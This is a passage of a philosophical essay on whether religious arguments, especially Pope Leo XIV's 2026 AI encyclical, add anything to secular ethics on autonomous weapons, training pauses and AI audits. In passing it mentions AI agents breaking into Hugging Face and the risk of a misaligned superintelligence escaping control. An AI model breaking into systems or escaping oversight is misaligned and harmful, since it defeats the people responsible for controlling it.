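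His account has the difficulty with infants and people with advanced dementia that Wolterstorff pointed out. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon tries to include them by protecting every being of a kind that can normally respond to reasons. Jeff McMahan's *Our Fellow Creatures* (2005) tests this idea with a case about original sin, the Christian doctrine that all human beings inherit a sinful nature. Suppose God, for no apparent reason, created one woman without original sin. A just God wouldn't send her to hell for belonging to a kind that normally has it. McMahan argues that moral status likewise depends on an individual's own characteristics, not on what is normal for the species.

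Unlike the theologians, McMahan accepts that human beings with the most severe cognitive impairments have no higher status than animals with comparable minds, apart from what their own families and friends may owe them. So secular ethics does not always reach the same conclusions as Leo. Kant's account covers anyone who can make choices, which includes most of the likely victims of an autonomous weapon or an AI-assisted coup. Secular philosophers disagree about the people it does not cover.

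Believers sometimes add that Kant took his ethics from religion. According to *Divine command*, his supreme principle of morality very probably came from Lutheran pietists such as Christian August Crusius. This history settles little by itself, since astronomy also owes a good deal to astrology and doesn't depend on astrology being true. The Catholic philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe took a stronger position. She is the main example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theological Voluntarism* (2002) of the view that some moral concepts developed alongside belief in God and stop making sense without it. A Kantian can answer that each person's own reason is the lawgiver behind moral obligation. Anscombe thought the idea of making laws for oneself absurd, and it is fair to ask why someone who made such a law couldn't repeal it.

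### The Euthyphro dilemma and machine killing

In Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. Christian Miller's *Euthyphro Dilemma* sets out the objections that philosophers have developed from this question against basing morality on God's commands. These objections apply to the claim that delegating killing to a machine is wrong because God forbids it.

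1. Either God forbids it because it is wrong, or it is wrong because God forbids it.
2. If God forbids it because it is wrong, then something about the act already makes it wrong. Perhaps the trouble is that no person decides on the particular death. An atheist can give the same reason, so the argument doesn't need the prohibition.
3. If it is wrong only because God forbids it, then it would have been a duty had God commanded it. So would torturing a child.
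4. A believer will say that God is good and would never command such things. But if "good" only means that God keeps his own commands, his goodness rules nothing out.
5. God either has a reason for the prohibition or has none. Without a reason, it is arbitrary. With one, the reason seems to make the act wrong by itself, and the command adds nothing.

The best-known reply comes from the American philosopher Robert Adams, who separates goodness from obligation. In his view, things are good because they resemble God, whose nature, rather than his decisions, sets the standard of goodness. *Divine Command Theories of Ethics* describes this as a theistic Platonism, with God in the place of Plato's Form of the Good. Obligation, Adams thinks, requires someone who makes a demand, and he identifies wrongness with being contrary to the commands of a loving God. Since a loving God wouldn't command torture,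 steps 3 and 4 lose most of their force. A critic can still ask whether love is good because God is loving. Adams's defenders can correctly reply that every account of goodness has to take something as basic, but an atheist may prefer to take love as basic rather than God.

Step 5 is harder to answer. Miller suggests that the reasons for and against an act often conflict, and that God's command could then settle the matter. Autonomous weapons fit this description fairly well, because a very accurate one might spare civilians, but no person would have judged the individual case. But no scripture mentions such weapons, so to find out what God commands, a believer has to weigh the same reasons as everyone else, or trust a church that has weighed them.

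Adams also compares wrongness with water, which people could recognise long before anyone knew it was H2O. Likewise, he holds, believers and unbelievers share a concept of wrongness, even if unbelievers are mistaken about what wrongness ultimately is. An atheist can therefore know that an act is wrong, and Adams offers a better ground for the same moral conclusions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the answers to the classic objections plausible but warns that they expose the theory to another objection, that even theists have too little reason to adopt it.

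Natural law theorists accept step 2 because they think reason can discover what makes an act wrong. In their tradition, whose central figure is Thomas Aquinas, God grounds morality by creating human nature, not by issuing commands that could have been different. The dilemma therefore poses little problem for their view, but they concede that a non-believer can reach the conclusion.

Papal teaching on society relies on this. In Villanova University's *Pope Leo XIV Releases First Encyclical*, the legal scholar Patrick Brennan says that Leo XIII and his successors translated Catholic principles into terms the wider world could understand. A natural law theorist can still hold that atheists cannot fully explain why human nature has proper ends, and that revelation helps people whose reasoning goes astray. But even without that explanation or help, an atheist may have every premise needed for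 the argument against the weapon.

### Agreement in law, disagreement over words

If unbelievers can reach Leo's conclusions by reason, one would expect them to have reached some already. David Scheffer, the first US ambassador-at-large for war crimes issues, finds that they have. In *The Pope's Mandate on AI Is a Moral Safeguard for Our Times* (2026), he judges that the encyclical closely echoes established international law. Leo's limits on warfare match the principles of the UN Charter, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the laws of war. Scheffer reads the demands on companies as an update of corporate social responsibility, whose most prominent recent statement is a set of principles on business and human rights that the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Leo asks for transparent supply chains, ethical due diligence and cooperation among platforms to counter exploitation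 in the digital economy, most of which would be familiar to a corporate lawyer.

Catholic writers have noticed the overlap too. In paragraph 199, Leo writes that a "generic type of ethics" is not enough for AI weapons. Catholic Moral Theology's *Is the Ethic Behind Just War Outdated?* treats his meaning as unclear, but points out that if he means an ethic common to everyone, that ethic has already produced criteria for judging weapons, in military ethics and international law as well as in Catholic teaching.

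This is strong evidence against the claim that Leo's theology leads to new conclusions about war or business, but weaker evidence about the grounds for those conclusions. The Universal Declaration proclaims that all human beings are born free and equal in dignity and rights but gives no reason, so believers and atheists can support it for different reasons.

Michael Nugent, a secularist who shares most of Leo's concerns about AI, suspects in *A more moral AI?* that the secular and Catholic positions agree less than they seem to. Reading the encyclical reminds him of funeral masses where someone speaks knowledgeably about a dead friend and then the priest says that the friend is looking down from heaven. He argues that Leo uses "dignity" in its Catholic theological sense, not as secular philosophy or human rights law uses it. People can overlook this difference while they discuss whether to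 act, but it matters once they discuss how to act.

Nugent gives no example, but suppose a government required medical AI to respect human dignity. A Catholic official might want the system to refuse to help patients select embryos or arrange an assisted death. A secular colleague might think that respecting dignity means carrying out the patient's decision. Both could support the law but disagree about what to tell the engineers.

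Nugent's point probably goes too far as a claim about meaning. Adams once held that "obligatory" had a separate meaning in Jewish and Christian speech, but he abandoned the idea in response to objections. One was that believers and atheists could never contradict each other by using the word if they meant different things by it. The two officials clearly do contradict each other, so they more likely share a concept of dignity, as a worth that every person has, and disagree about who counts as a person and what respect requires. The practical problem remains, but it should be smaller for autonomous weapons than for medicine, because the parties mostly agree about who the victims are.

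Nugent still urges secularists to work with the Church where they reach the same conclusions. He also applies the reasoning in paragraph 107 to the Church itself. If the ethical frameworks inside AI systems need open discussion because a few people shouldn't determine morality for everyone else, he asks, why should the Church's moral teaching escape the same scrutiny?

### Whether human responses can justify themselves

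A believer has a good answer to Harcourt: human responses have often excluded people. McMahan, arguing from secular premises, gives examples. Many earlier societies saw no more reason to respect the corpses of outsiders than those of animals. In the fairly recent past, people with severe cognitive impairments were mostly neglected in dismal institutions. If shared practices conferred moral status, these people would have had less of it then than they have now, which McMahan considers plainly unacceptable. Describing today's kinder practice doesn't show that it is better than the old one.

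The responses could also spread to machines. Diamond observes that people name their pets, let them into the house and talk to them, and so give them "some part of the character of a person". The reason is not that pets have some capacity that entitles them to this treatment. Nothing obvious would stop people from treating a robot the same way, and Harcourt himself mentions the crowds who cheered the robot winner of a half-marathon in Beijing.

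Harcourt could reply that cheering is different from mourning. On his account, people's responses to each other depend on vulnerable bodies, on faces that others can read, and on the knowledge that everyone has been born and will die. But a company could give a machine a readable face to attract such responses. If people did respond that way, Harcourt would presumably want to call it a mistake, and he would need a standard other than the responses themselves to do so.

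Miller notes that the Euthyphro dilemma also arises for theories that base value on human responses. If people respond to one another as special because they are special, Harcourt still has to explain what makes them special, which is the question Kant and Wolterstorff tried to answer. If people are special only because of those responses, their status could change with people's habits.

Diamond anticipates part of this objection and asks whether her view would justify slavery. She treats slavery and enmity as cases in which people withdraw a recognition that they already have. When a dying man frees his slaves, a hardheaded slave-owning neighbour thinks him foolish, but would think him mad if he had freed his cows. She also recalls George Orwell, who went to the Spanish Civil War to shoot fascists. He could not bring himself to shoot a half-dressed enemy soldier who was holding up his trousers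 as he ran, because he saw the man as a fellow creature. A critic of slavery can therefore appeal to something that the slave owner half knows.

Diamond's account probably describes how people change their minds better than Kant's does. But it works only if people who act cruelly still have the recognition she describes, and she grants that a sight like Orwell's doesn't compel everyone who can understand its force. She has little to say to someone who never had the response. She thinks abstract principles would persuade such a person even less, which may be true, but failing to persuade people doesn't make a principle false.

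McMahan similarly argues that if human beings owed each other respect only because of a special tie among themselves, a Martian would have no direct reason to respect them. An AI agent would be in the Martian's position if it could act for moral reasons. Kant's argument handles this case better because he addressed it to every rational being, not only to humans.

The believer's reply therefore succeeds against Harcourt and Diamond on justification, but it doesn't show that the justification has to come from God. Kantians can also say that excluding outsiders was always wrong, whatever people felt at the time, and McMahan says so without relying on Kant or God.

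The history also favours theology less than a believer might hope. Catholic News Service's *Encyclical* reports that Leo used the same letter on AI to ask pardon for the Church's role in slavery. Generations of Christians taught that all people bear God's image while some of them bought and sold human beings. The doctrine did not prevent this, though it gave later Christians a reason to condemn it, which a bare description of human responses could not have done. The believer's clearest advantage over Kant concerns infants and people with severe impairments, but even there the theological account depends on the disputed claim that God's love can create worth.

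## The view that religious responses console but do not guide

Some critics think religious statements about AI usually make people feel better about a frightening technology without helping anyone decide what to do about it. For example, the directors of an AI company could accept Wolterstorff's view that God's love gives every human being equal worth and still have no better idea whether to train a more powerful model.

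Such critics often treat three charges as one: that people hold religious beliefs because the beliefs soothe them, that religious advice is too general to decide a hard case, and that comfort makes people try less hard. Any one of these could be true without the others. Someone may believe in God purely for comfort and still obey hundreds of precise rules about food and work. A vague document can leave its readers uncomfortable. A soldier who is sure of heaven may fight harder than one who is not.

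### Marx on the chain and Freud on the father

Karl Marx called religion "the opium of the people" in the introduction to a planned study, *A Contribution to the Critique of Hegel's Philosophy of Right*, which he wrote in the winter of 1843–44. He is more sympathetic to believers in the passage than the slogan suggests. He describes religious suffering as both an expression of real suffering and a protest against it, and he calls religion "the heart of a heartless world" shortly before he compares it to opium. Europeans of the time took opium as an ordinary painkiller, which relieves real pain but doesn't treat its cause.

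Marx thought the criticism of religion in Germany was essentially finished, and he wanted to move on to law and politics. He compares religious comfort to imaginary flowers on a chain, which critics have picked so that people will throw off the chain rather than go on wearing it bare. In his view, people need illusions because of the conditions they live in, so the remedy is to change those conditions. Applied to AI, his complaint would be that a clerk who has lost her job to software hears a sermon on her dignity when she needs some power over the software's owners.

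The view that religious responses console but do not guide fits Leo XIV's *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) less well than one might expect. In paragraph 5, Leo asks who holds technological power and answers that it is now mainly private companies, often transnational ones, with more resources than many governments. Marx wanted this kind of question to replace theology. The two would still disagree about the remedy, since Leo wants to regulate the owners and Marx wanted to overthrow every relation that debases human beings.

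In *The Future of an Illusion* (1927), Sigmund Freud starts from people's helplessness before earthquakes, disease and death. Every adult has been this helpless before, as a small child with a father who both frightened and protected them. Adults therefore imagine fatherlike beings behind the forces of nature, so that they have someone to plead with. These gods have three tasks: they drive away the terrors of nature, reconcile people to fate and especially to death, and make up for what people suffer by living together in society. A machine that even its makers don't understand, and that might escape their control, is a new source of helplessness, so Freud would presumably expect people to turn to such gods again.

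### Wishful beliefs about God and about machines

Freud accepts the usual reply to his argument, that the origin of a belief does not settle whether it is true. By an "illusion" he means a belief that people hold largely because they wish it were true, and he says that illusions need not be false. A girl may believe that a prince will come for her, and occasionally one does. He also admits that most religious doctrines cannot be refuted.

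Freud's better argument is that if people want a protecting God so badly that they would believe in one whether or not he existed, the number of believers is weak evidence that he does. Freud also finds it very odd that the universe should be arranged exactly as people would like. A believer can answer with other reasons for the belief, such as a philosophical argument or historical testimony. Freud gives believers grounds for checking those reasons, but psychology can't show whether the reasons are good.

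The same suspicion applies to unbelievers. According to an encyclopedia entry on *The Future of an Illusion*, Freud's friend Pastor Pfister answered the book in 1928 with a pamphlet called *The Illusion of a Future*. The title turns the accusation back on Freud's trust in science. Freud had anticipated this charge in his book, where an imaginary opponent calls him the real dreamer. He grants that his hopes may be illusions too, but claims that he would give them up if experience went against them. That is a reasonable test, and a hard one for some people in the AI industry. An executive who expects his company to learn to control its models just in time obviously wants to believe it, so it is fair to ask him what result would change his mind.

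The most likely example of a comforting belief in Leo's teaching on AI is his claim, in paragraph 99 of his encyclical, that machines only imitate human intelligence. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, suspects in *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI* that this belief has done harm. He welcomes much of the encyclical but objects that Leo never discusses the existential risk from a misaligned superintelligence, meaning an AI that is far more capable than people and has goals that conflict with theirs. He considers paragraph 99 the best clue to the omission, because a person who denies that machines have real intelligence can easily assume that they will never challenge humanity's position. If he is right, a belief that reassures people about their special place has also kept them from seeing a danger.

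Häggström is guessing at Leo's reasons, and the mistake he describes isn't specifically religious. He finds the same view of machines, with the same lack of concern about extinction, among secular AI ethicists such as Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru. He respects the view more in a pope, who can appeal to immortal souls to explain what a brain has that a computer lacks. In either case, it doesn't follow that a machine is safe because it doesn't really understand. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face whether or not anything in them understood what it was doing. A Catholic can accept all of paragraph 99 and still fear that a machine without understanding will kill a great many people. The Vatican's 2025 note combined the two positions.

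### Complaints that the encyclical is vague

The encyclical disappointed several Christian writers for reasons that have little to do with superintelligence. In The Lamp's *We Have to Do It Ourselves*, the Catholic magazine's editor calls Leo's letter "not compelling" and finds its reflections on human uniqueness lofty but without consequences. He doubts that it would give a programmer second thoughts about the transformation of his industry, or make a doctor wonder whether patients should describe their symptoms to a chatbot. His wife suggested that Leo could have been more definite by banning or restricting AI in Catholic schools, or by requiring students to write their exams by hand.

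The historian David Engels makes a similar complaint in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an essay named after the encyclical. He wants to know whether Christians should use AI, genetic enhancement or brain-computer interfaces, and within what limits. Apart from a rejection of autonomous weapons, he finds only "a few general moral platitudes" in the encyclical on these questions. He accuses Leo of passing responsibility to governments and international bodies, which Engels distrusts. He also suspects that the Pope and his advisers are somewhat naive about the possibility that a technology they regard as an instrument will develop a life of its own. This is close to Häggström's worry, but Engels mostly fears what such technology would do to people's longing for God.

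Joshua Treviño, an Orthodox Christian, is the mildest of these critics. In Engelsberg Ideas' *What the Vatican gets right, and wrong, about AI*, he says that nothing in the encyclical is wrong and that its main criticisms of AI succeed. He objects that it lacks focus and reads like two letters, one on war and one on human nature. The omission he notes is angels and demons. Christians have always believed in intelligent beings that are not human, and Treviño thinks the Church will need that tradition when an AI plausibly claims to be conscious, because people who think that abilities confer rights will then have no answer. He recommends *Quo Vadis Humanitas*, which the Church's International Theological Commission issued in March 2026.

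None of these three writers thinks religion is unable to guide people. Treviño wants more theology. Engels wants the Church to say "No" and to treat that refusal as binding on believers. The Lamp's editor expects little from encyclicals, but he thinks a pope who is unsure his conclusions will last should stick to making laws. His example of the schools is the most damaging of their criticisms because Leo can make rules for Catholic classrooms, even though he can't stop a training run in California.

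### Three decisions

In paragraph 3 of the encyclical, Leo XIV writes that the Church's social teaching contains principles, criteria for judgement and "concrete guidelines for action". People who have to make decisions about AI could fairly ask for those guidelines, and judge by that standard whether the encyclical is too vague.

Suppose a company is deciding whether to pause training a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence. In paragraph 107, which Häggström quotes with approval, Leo calls for political involvement that can slow things down "when everything is accelerating". In paragraph 98, he says that even the designers of these systems have a limited understanding of how they work. These passages favour caution and count against a company that rejects any outside power to stop it. But the directors also need to know which test result should trigger a pause, how long it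 should last, and whether to pause alone while less careful competitors continue. Leo's concern about concentrated power doesn't settle the last question, since a company that pauses may hand its lead to another.

Häggström's objection matters most for the decision whether to stop training. The strongest reason to stop is that the next model might escape control and do irreversible damage. Someone who leaves that out has to argue from unemployment, surveillance or the speed of social change, and these may not outweigh the medical benefits that a pause would delay. Leo therefore supports slowing down but omits the argument that would best justify it.

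A navy considering a defensive weapon gets a clearer answer, at least in some cases. Even Engels counts the rejection of autonomous weapons as definite. Human dignity doesn't count against a ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles without human approval, and it is a good reason to protect the sailors, although the rejection taken literally would cover such a gun. The rejection clearly applies to an automatic gun that guards a base by shooting at anyone who approaches, even though that gun is also defensive. A system that shoots at aircraft is harder to judge, because some aircraft have crews.

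A Catholic officer would normally turn to just war theory for such a case. The theory sets out the conditions under which going to war, and particular acts in war, can be morally permitted. Its rules about sparing civilians and avoiding excessive harm suit the problem well, but Leo calls the theory outdated in the same encyclical. The editor of The Lamp thinks the word too strong and suggests saying instead that modern warfare makes the conditions for a just war very hard to satisfy. On that reading, the officer can still use the old rules. If Leo means that the theory itself is obsolete, the officer has lost the most practical guidance that Catholic tradition had to offer.

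In paragraph 107, Leo asks for open discussion of the ethical frameworks inside AI systems and for shared standards by which to judge them. Both requirements rule out a company that certifies itself in private, and an auditor who checks only whether the model is secure and not whose values it follows. Leo does not say whether the auditor should be a government agency, a private firm or an international body. His principle of subsidiarity, which says that larger institutions should leave to smaller ones what the smaller ones can do well, suggests starting with national regulators and going to an international body where they are too weak. But a company could use the same principle to argue that the industry should be allowed to try auditing itself first.

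An auditor also needs independence and access. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had six days on OpenAI's premises, and a regulator who accepted Leo's principles would still have to decide whether six days is enough. Engels doubts the Vatican's independence. Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, spoke at the encyclical's official presentation, and Engels compares the association to putting a fox in charge of the henhouse. He offers no evidence that Anthropic influenced Leo's teaching, but anyone who wants the Church to help judge AI companies should take the concern seriously.

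The charge of vagueness is therefore about half right. Leo excludes some answers to each question, including the most important one about weapons that target people, and leaves the rest to others. A secular philosopher would have to do much the same, since Kant's rule against treating people merely as means doesn't determine how long a pause should last either. Generality is also practical, because an encyclical that set a limit on computing power might look foolish within a year. But if the encyclical is only as specific as a declaration of human rights, it helps the person who has to decide no more than the declaration would. Nor does this defence excuse Leo's silence about exam rules in Catholic schools.

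### Whether comfort reduces effort

Freud compares religious consolation to a sleeping draught that someone has taken for decades. He hopes that people who stop expecting anything from heaven will put the energy they save into life on earth. For AI, the worry is that believers will leave the prevention of a catastrophe to God. (Theologians disagree about whether a belief in providence permits this.)

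In paragraphs 210–213 of his letter, Leo XIV teaches that hope demands action. He treats the feeling of being too small to matter as resignation, which a Christian should resist. In paragraph 6, he complains that most people are watching AI develop from a distance and "merely hoping for the best", so he clearly means a different sort of hope. In paragraph 2, he writes that God will bless every genuine effort for the good. A person who believes this has a reason to write to a legislator even if doing so will almost certainly change nothing.

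These paragraphs show that a Catholic who uses faith as an excuse for doing nothing is ignoring the Pope. Only evidence about behaviour could show how many Catholics do this, or whether religious comfort makes people do less.

Religious comfort probably helps people who are too afraid to act and makes complacent people more complacent, and a preacher speaks to both at once. Freud himself grants that people who imagine gods behind the forces of nature are no longer paralysed by fear and "can at least react". He thought their reactions, such as pleading and bribery, were aimed at beings who weren't there, but a person who has calmed down can also do something useful.

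Kant gave the best-known argument that moral effort needs hope. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), it runs roughly like this:

1. Morality requires people to work for the "highest good", a world in which everyone is virtuous and as happy as their virtue deserves.
2. Nobody can rationally work for something that they believe to be impossible.
3. Nature doesn't reliably reward virtue, and human effort can't make it do so.
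4. Anyone who takes the duty seriously must therefore assume that a God exists who can bring virtue and happiness together.

Kant calls this conclusion a postulate, something a person has to assume in order to act, rather than a proof of God's existence. Two years later he illustrated it with an honest atheist modelled on the philosopher Spinoza. This man does good without expecting a reward, but he sees other good people suffer poverty, illness and early death, and all of them end in the grave. Kant thinks the man must eventually either give up his goal as impossible or accept that there is a God.

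Freud would call this an elaborate wish. Kant's contemporary Thomas Wizenmann had already made a similar objection, comparing Kant to a man in love who has dreamed up a perfect beauty and concludes that she must exist. Kant agreed that nobody may argue this way from a personal desire, but he replied that the need for God comes from reason, because it follows from a duty that everyone has. The reply works only if people have a duty to bring about the highest good. Many philosophers think people have a duty only to do what they can towards it, which doesn't require a guarantee of success.

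Preventing an AI catastrophe is a much smaller goal than making everyone as happy as they deserve. To campaign for a treaty, a person only has to believe that it might work, and an atheist can believe that. Kant asks for no more than this when he discusses hopes for peace and progress in an essay of 1793. He argues that people have a duty to pursue a moral aim as long as nobody has shown it to be impossible. Past failures don't show that an aim is impossible, he says, and they wouldn't justify giving up even on a technical aim such as balloon flight.

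Belief in God might make more difference to someone who thinks the chances are terrible. A researcher who gives humanity a one per cent chance of controlling superintelligence could find it hard to keep working, and believing that no honest effort is wasted might help her. But she could also continue because a one per cent chance of a very large good is still worth pursuing, or because she refuses to take part in something reckless. Kant shows that despair is an obstacle to moral effort, but not that only religion can remove it.

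### Comfort in a danger that people cannot control

Most people can do very little about AI. A schoolteacher in Manila has no role in running an AI company, and her vote doesn't affect which models American or Chinese firms train. A sermon that helps her sleep does some good even if it contains no advice, just as a hospice nurse does good without curing the patient.

People would criticise the nurse, however, if she comforted a patient with a treatable disease so well that he missed his operation. This is essentially Marx's complaint. Whether it applies to AI depends on whether the danger is beyond control, which depends partly on what people do together. The teacher can't change much alone, but millions of people like her could put pressure on their governments. If they all accept comfort and stay at home because they think the danger is already beyond control, their inaction may make it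 so.

False comfort can also do harm. A doctor who tells a dying man that he will recover deprives him of the chance to say goodbye. Freud had this sort of objection to religion, and he wanted people to learn resignation, but only toward things that nobody can change. Leo condemns resignation in people who could still do something, however small, so the two men disagree less than their words suggest. Neither gives the teacher a reason to ignore a petition that might help.

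Some religious comfort does not depend on a promise that things will turn out well. In the Bible's psalms of lament, people complain to God about suffering that has not ended, and Psalm 88 finishes in darkness, without any rescue. A congregation can pray it together after reading the news about AI without pretending that the danger is small. Its members learn nothing about audits or training runs by doing so, and an atheist might find the same relief among friends. But people usually suffer less when they share their fear, and that has some value even when it doesn't help anyone decide what to do.

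## The view that religion supplies language and motives, not new premises

Harcourt may be right that unbelievers can justify most of Leo's conclusions about AI without God. But people also have to notice a moral problem, find words that make others see it, and care enough to act. Defenders of a middle view think religious traditions are good at this and secular ethics is often poor at it. They don't ask atheists to accept any new premise about God.

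Their view partly answers a problem about democracy. Suppose a member of parliament wants to ban weapons that select human targets because every person bears God's image. The state would enforce the ban on arms makers who don't believe in God, and they could fairly complain that she is imposing her religion on them unless she also has a reason they could accept. But if she has such a reason, it is hard to see what the religious one adds.

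### Reasons that everyone could accept

The American philosopher John Rawls (1997), in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, gave the standard account of public reason, the requirement that people justify laws by reasons that citizens of different beliefs could accept. Understanding the reasons is not enough. Michael Servetus, whom the authorities in Geneva burned for heresy in 1553, could understand why Calvin wanted him dead, but nobody could expect him to accept the reason as a free and equal citizen.

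Rawls allows people to bring religious arguments into political debate at any time, as long as proper political reasons for the same law follow "in due course", a condition he calls the proviso. The member of parliament may quote Genesis if she or her allies also argue, say, from the equal right to life. Rawls leaves open how soon they must do so and which of them has the duty. He thinks the campaigners against slavery and the American civil rights movement satisfied the proviso, despite their religious language, because their doctrines supported basic constitutional values.

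The requirement is a moral duty, not a legal one, and is narrower than its critics sometimes suppose. It covers constitutional questions and matters of basic justice, and applies mainly to judges, officials and candidates for office. Churches belong to what Rawls calls the "background culture", where people may argue as they like, so a pope can write an encyclical in purely religious terms without violating the requirement.

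It also restricts secular philosophers. Rawls distinguishes public reason from secular reason, and he treats a complete moral philosophy without God as he treats a religion. A Kantian legislator who wanted the ban because of a theory about rational nature would have to give her opponents a further reason, just as a Catholic would. But Rawls accepts Catholic ideas such as solidarity and the common good when people express them as political values.

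### Rorty's conversation-stopper

Richard Rorty, another American philosopher, was less patient with religious arguments in politics, and in a 1994 essay he called religion a "conversation-stopper". He thought that if someone at a public meeting opposes a law because it is against God's will, people outside her faith can only reply that they don't share it. He wanted believers to keep religion out of politics in exchange for the state leaving them free to practise it.

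Rorty partly withdrew the charge in 2003, after criticism from Nicholas Wolterstorff, the philosopher who bases human rights on God's love. Rorty accepted that Wolterstorff had as much right to cite the Bible for his political views as Rorty had to cite John Stuart Mill. He still disliked churches as organisations, but he decided that a conversation stops when a speaker appeals to a principle and won't argue about it, and that unbelievers do this too. For example, an executive who says that nobody can stop progress ends a discussion of AI about as effectively as a preacher who says that God forbids it.

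### Habermas on translation

In *Religion in the Public Sphere*, the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argues that Rawls asks too much of ordinary believers. Many don't have the knowledge or imagination to find secular equivalents for their beliefs. More seriously, a devout person relies on faith in everything she does, and can't switch to a different basis for her convictions when the subject is politics.

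Habermas therefore applies the requirement to institutions. People may argue in religious language in newspapers, meetings and sermons without adding secular reasons, but only secular reasons count in parliaments, courts and ministries. He would have the presiding officer of a parliament strike religious justifications from the minutes. Before a religious idea can influence a law, someone has to translate it into language accessible to everyone.

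He gives part of this work to unbelievers because leaving all of it to the religious would be unfair. Unbelievers have to take seriously the possibility that a religious statement contains something true. This is worth the effort because religious traditions are good at expressing moral intuitions, especially about living together with dignity, and secular people may have had the same intuitions and lost sight of them.

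His own example comes from a speech he gave a month after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Habermas (2001), in *Faith and Knowledge*, was discussing research on human embryos, and he translated the verse in Genesis that says God created human beings in his own image. He describes himself as having no ear for religion. The translation goes roughly like this:

1. God made human beings free, as God is free.
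2. God is completely different from his creatures, so being made by him does not put anyone in the power of an equal.
3. If a person chose someone else's genes to suit his own preferences, an equal would have taken God's place.
4. He would have determined part of what another person is, without being able to assume her agreement.
5. That would destroy the freedom that people have among equals.

An atheist can accept steps 4 and 5 while treating the first three as a story. The story is useful because it shows that the designer, unlike even an ambitious doctor, makes choices for another person that no human being is entitled to make.

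The same translation gives some support to Leo's complaint about a few people choosing the values of AI systems. A company that shapes how a billion people look for information and form opinions is in a position similar to the genetic designer's. Its influence is milder because users can argue with a chatbot or stop using it, while a person cannot get rid of the genes someone chose for her.

Habermas admits that translating religious ideas into secular language can remove part of their meaning: "Something was lost when sin became guilt." Guilt concerns the people someone has wronged, but sin is also an offence against God, who can forgive when the victims are no longer there to do so. Habermas connects the loss with the wish to undo wrongs done to the dead, which no human power can satisfy. If an autonomous weapon kills the wrong family, a court can punish a commander and compensate relatives,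 but it can do nothing for the people who died. Believers hope that the dead will be resurrected. Habermas says that losing this hope has left an emptiness, but that doesn't show the hope to be true.

Reset DOC's *Translating Truth* accepts that translating religious claims into secular language can help people learn from each other. But it argues that believers look for a truth beyond human communication, while secular thinkers like Habermas look for one within it. A translation may therefore preserve the rest of a religious claim but lose the believer's reason for accepting it.

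### Whether anyone needs the filter

Jeffrey Stout, an American philosopher of religion, thinks democratic debate doesn't need such a filter. In his 2004 book *Democracy and Tradition*, he argues that people show respect by giving their actual reasons and answering those of others, and that they don't have to restrict themselves to premises everyone shares. An unbeliever can question a religious reason on its own terms, which Stout calls immanent criticism. For instance, if a Christian investor says AI companies should go as fast as they can because God gave humanity dominion over the earth, an atheist can ask him what he makes of the Tower of Babel.

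Rawls allows something similar, which he calls conjecture. A person may argue from premises she thinks others hold, provided she says openly that she doesn't share them. But he does not count this as public reasoning, because a law still needs a justification that all citizens could accept.

Habermas has a stronger reply, directed at Wolterstorff. Without a filter, a religious majority could pass laws on purely religious grounds, and the outvoted minority would be unable to assess the reasons for them. He regards this as repression even if the vote was fair. A follower of Stout could answer that constitutional rights protect minorities better than rules about speech do. But rights don't cover everything. A parliament might require every chatbot in schools to teach that human beings bear God's image, and an atheist parent could reasonably demand a justification that doesn't assume God.

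Habermas's argument supports a condition on the official justification of a law, and he seems right about that. But Stout seems right about the debate. Habermas's argument doesn't obviously support deleting what a legislator said there, since the minority can read her words and still insist on a better reason.

### A translation of one sentence

In paragraph 128 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, at the end of his discussion of transhumanism, Leo writes that a person's future is not calculable. A Christian will hear this as a claim about freedom and grace. People can change their lives, and God helps them do it, so no record of what someone has done settles what she will become. Taken literally, Leo's statement is doubtful, since insurers routinely calculate life expectancy.

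Suppose a parole board uses software that estimates how likely a prisoner is to commit another crime. A secular version of Leo's sentence might be that no authority may treat a prediction about a person as settling what she will do. This keeps the idea that people can change and are more than their data. It is also more useful to a court than the original, because the board would have to hear the prisoner, consider evidence that she has changed, and give reasons she can challenge, while insurers could still calculate averages.

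The safer justification for the secular rule is that the prisoner herself has to decide what to do, and can't leave the decision to a forecast of her own behaviour. Other people respect this when they reason with her as someone who is still deciding. This argument is close to Kant's, doesn't mention God, and holds however accurate the software becomes. The more obvious justification is that predictions are often wrong, but a better program would weaken a rule based on that, just as a weapon that recognised surrender reliably would weaken part of the Red Cross's case.

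The secular rule still leaves out some of the religious original. A man who has failed eleven times to stop drinking has poor evidence that he will succeed on the twelfth attempt. The rule requires others to give him a hearing but gives him no reason to expect success, whereas Leo's teaching on grace promises him help. The rule also does little for a woman with advanced dementia, who no longer makes many decisions. In Christian belief, she still has a future with God that death won't end.

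An atheist will say that the translation removed two mistakes. Whether it lost something true depends on whether God exists. The atheist can still accept that the sentence draws attention to a real danger in treating people as forecasts. But that point isn't exclusive to religion in this case, because secular critics of criminal risk scores had been making it for years.

Theologians have also tried to translate religious ideas directly for AI developers. Drake and Emmer de Albuquerque Green describe an "Oxford Oath for AI Practitioners", which an Oxford group wrote from theological sources for a largely secular readership. The oath ranks human beings and their interests above those of AI. The two researchers trace this ranking to a concern for the common good of humanity that many religions share. An engineer can follow the rule without knowing its origin. But if an AI system turned out to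 have interests of its own, she would want to know why human interests matter more, and the translated rule alone doesn't include a reason. Drake and Emmer de Albuquerque Green also warn against imposing "a bland uniformity" on people who reason differently about morality.

### Motives and religious practice

Motives may be harder to translate than ideas. Habermas describes faith as a source of energy for a person's whole life as well as a set of doctrines. If he is right, someone who adopts a religious idea without the religion may not gain that energy. An engineer who accepts the rule about predictions may forget it by the next deadline, and has fewer reminders than a churchgoer who hears every week that no one is beyond grace.

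Habermas seems to have given religious practice more weight as he grew older. In 2004 he debated Joseph Ratzinger, the cardinal who became Pope Benedict XVI the next year. According to Commonweal, Habermas came to stress that a living Christian faith grounded in the Eucharist, the rite in which Christians share bread and wine, still matters today. A written argument can't replace a rite that people perform together, but a trade union or a political movement can also bring people together regularly and remind them what they owe each other.

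Rawls also thinks that citizens' deeper beliefs, religious or not, give democratic principles "enduring strength and vigor". Religion helped motivate the movement against slavery, but slaveholders had religious motives too. The middle view therefore still needs secular ethics, or some other independent standard, for judging which motives deserve encouragement.

### How theologians and engineers read the same designs

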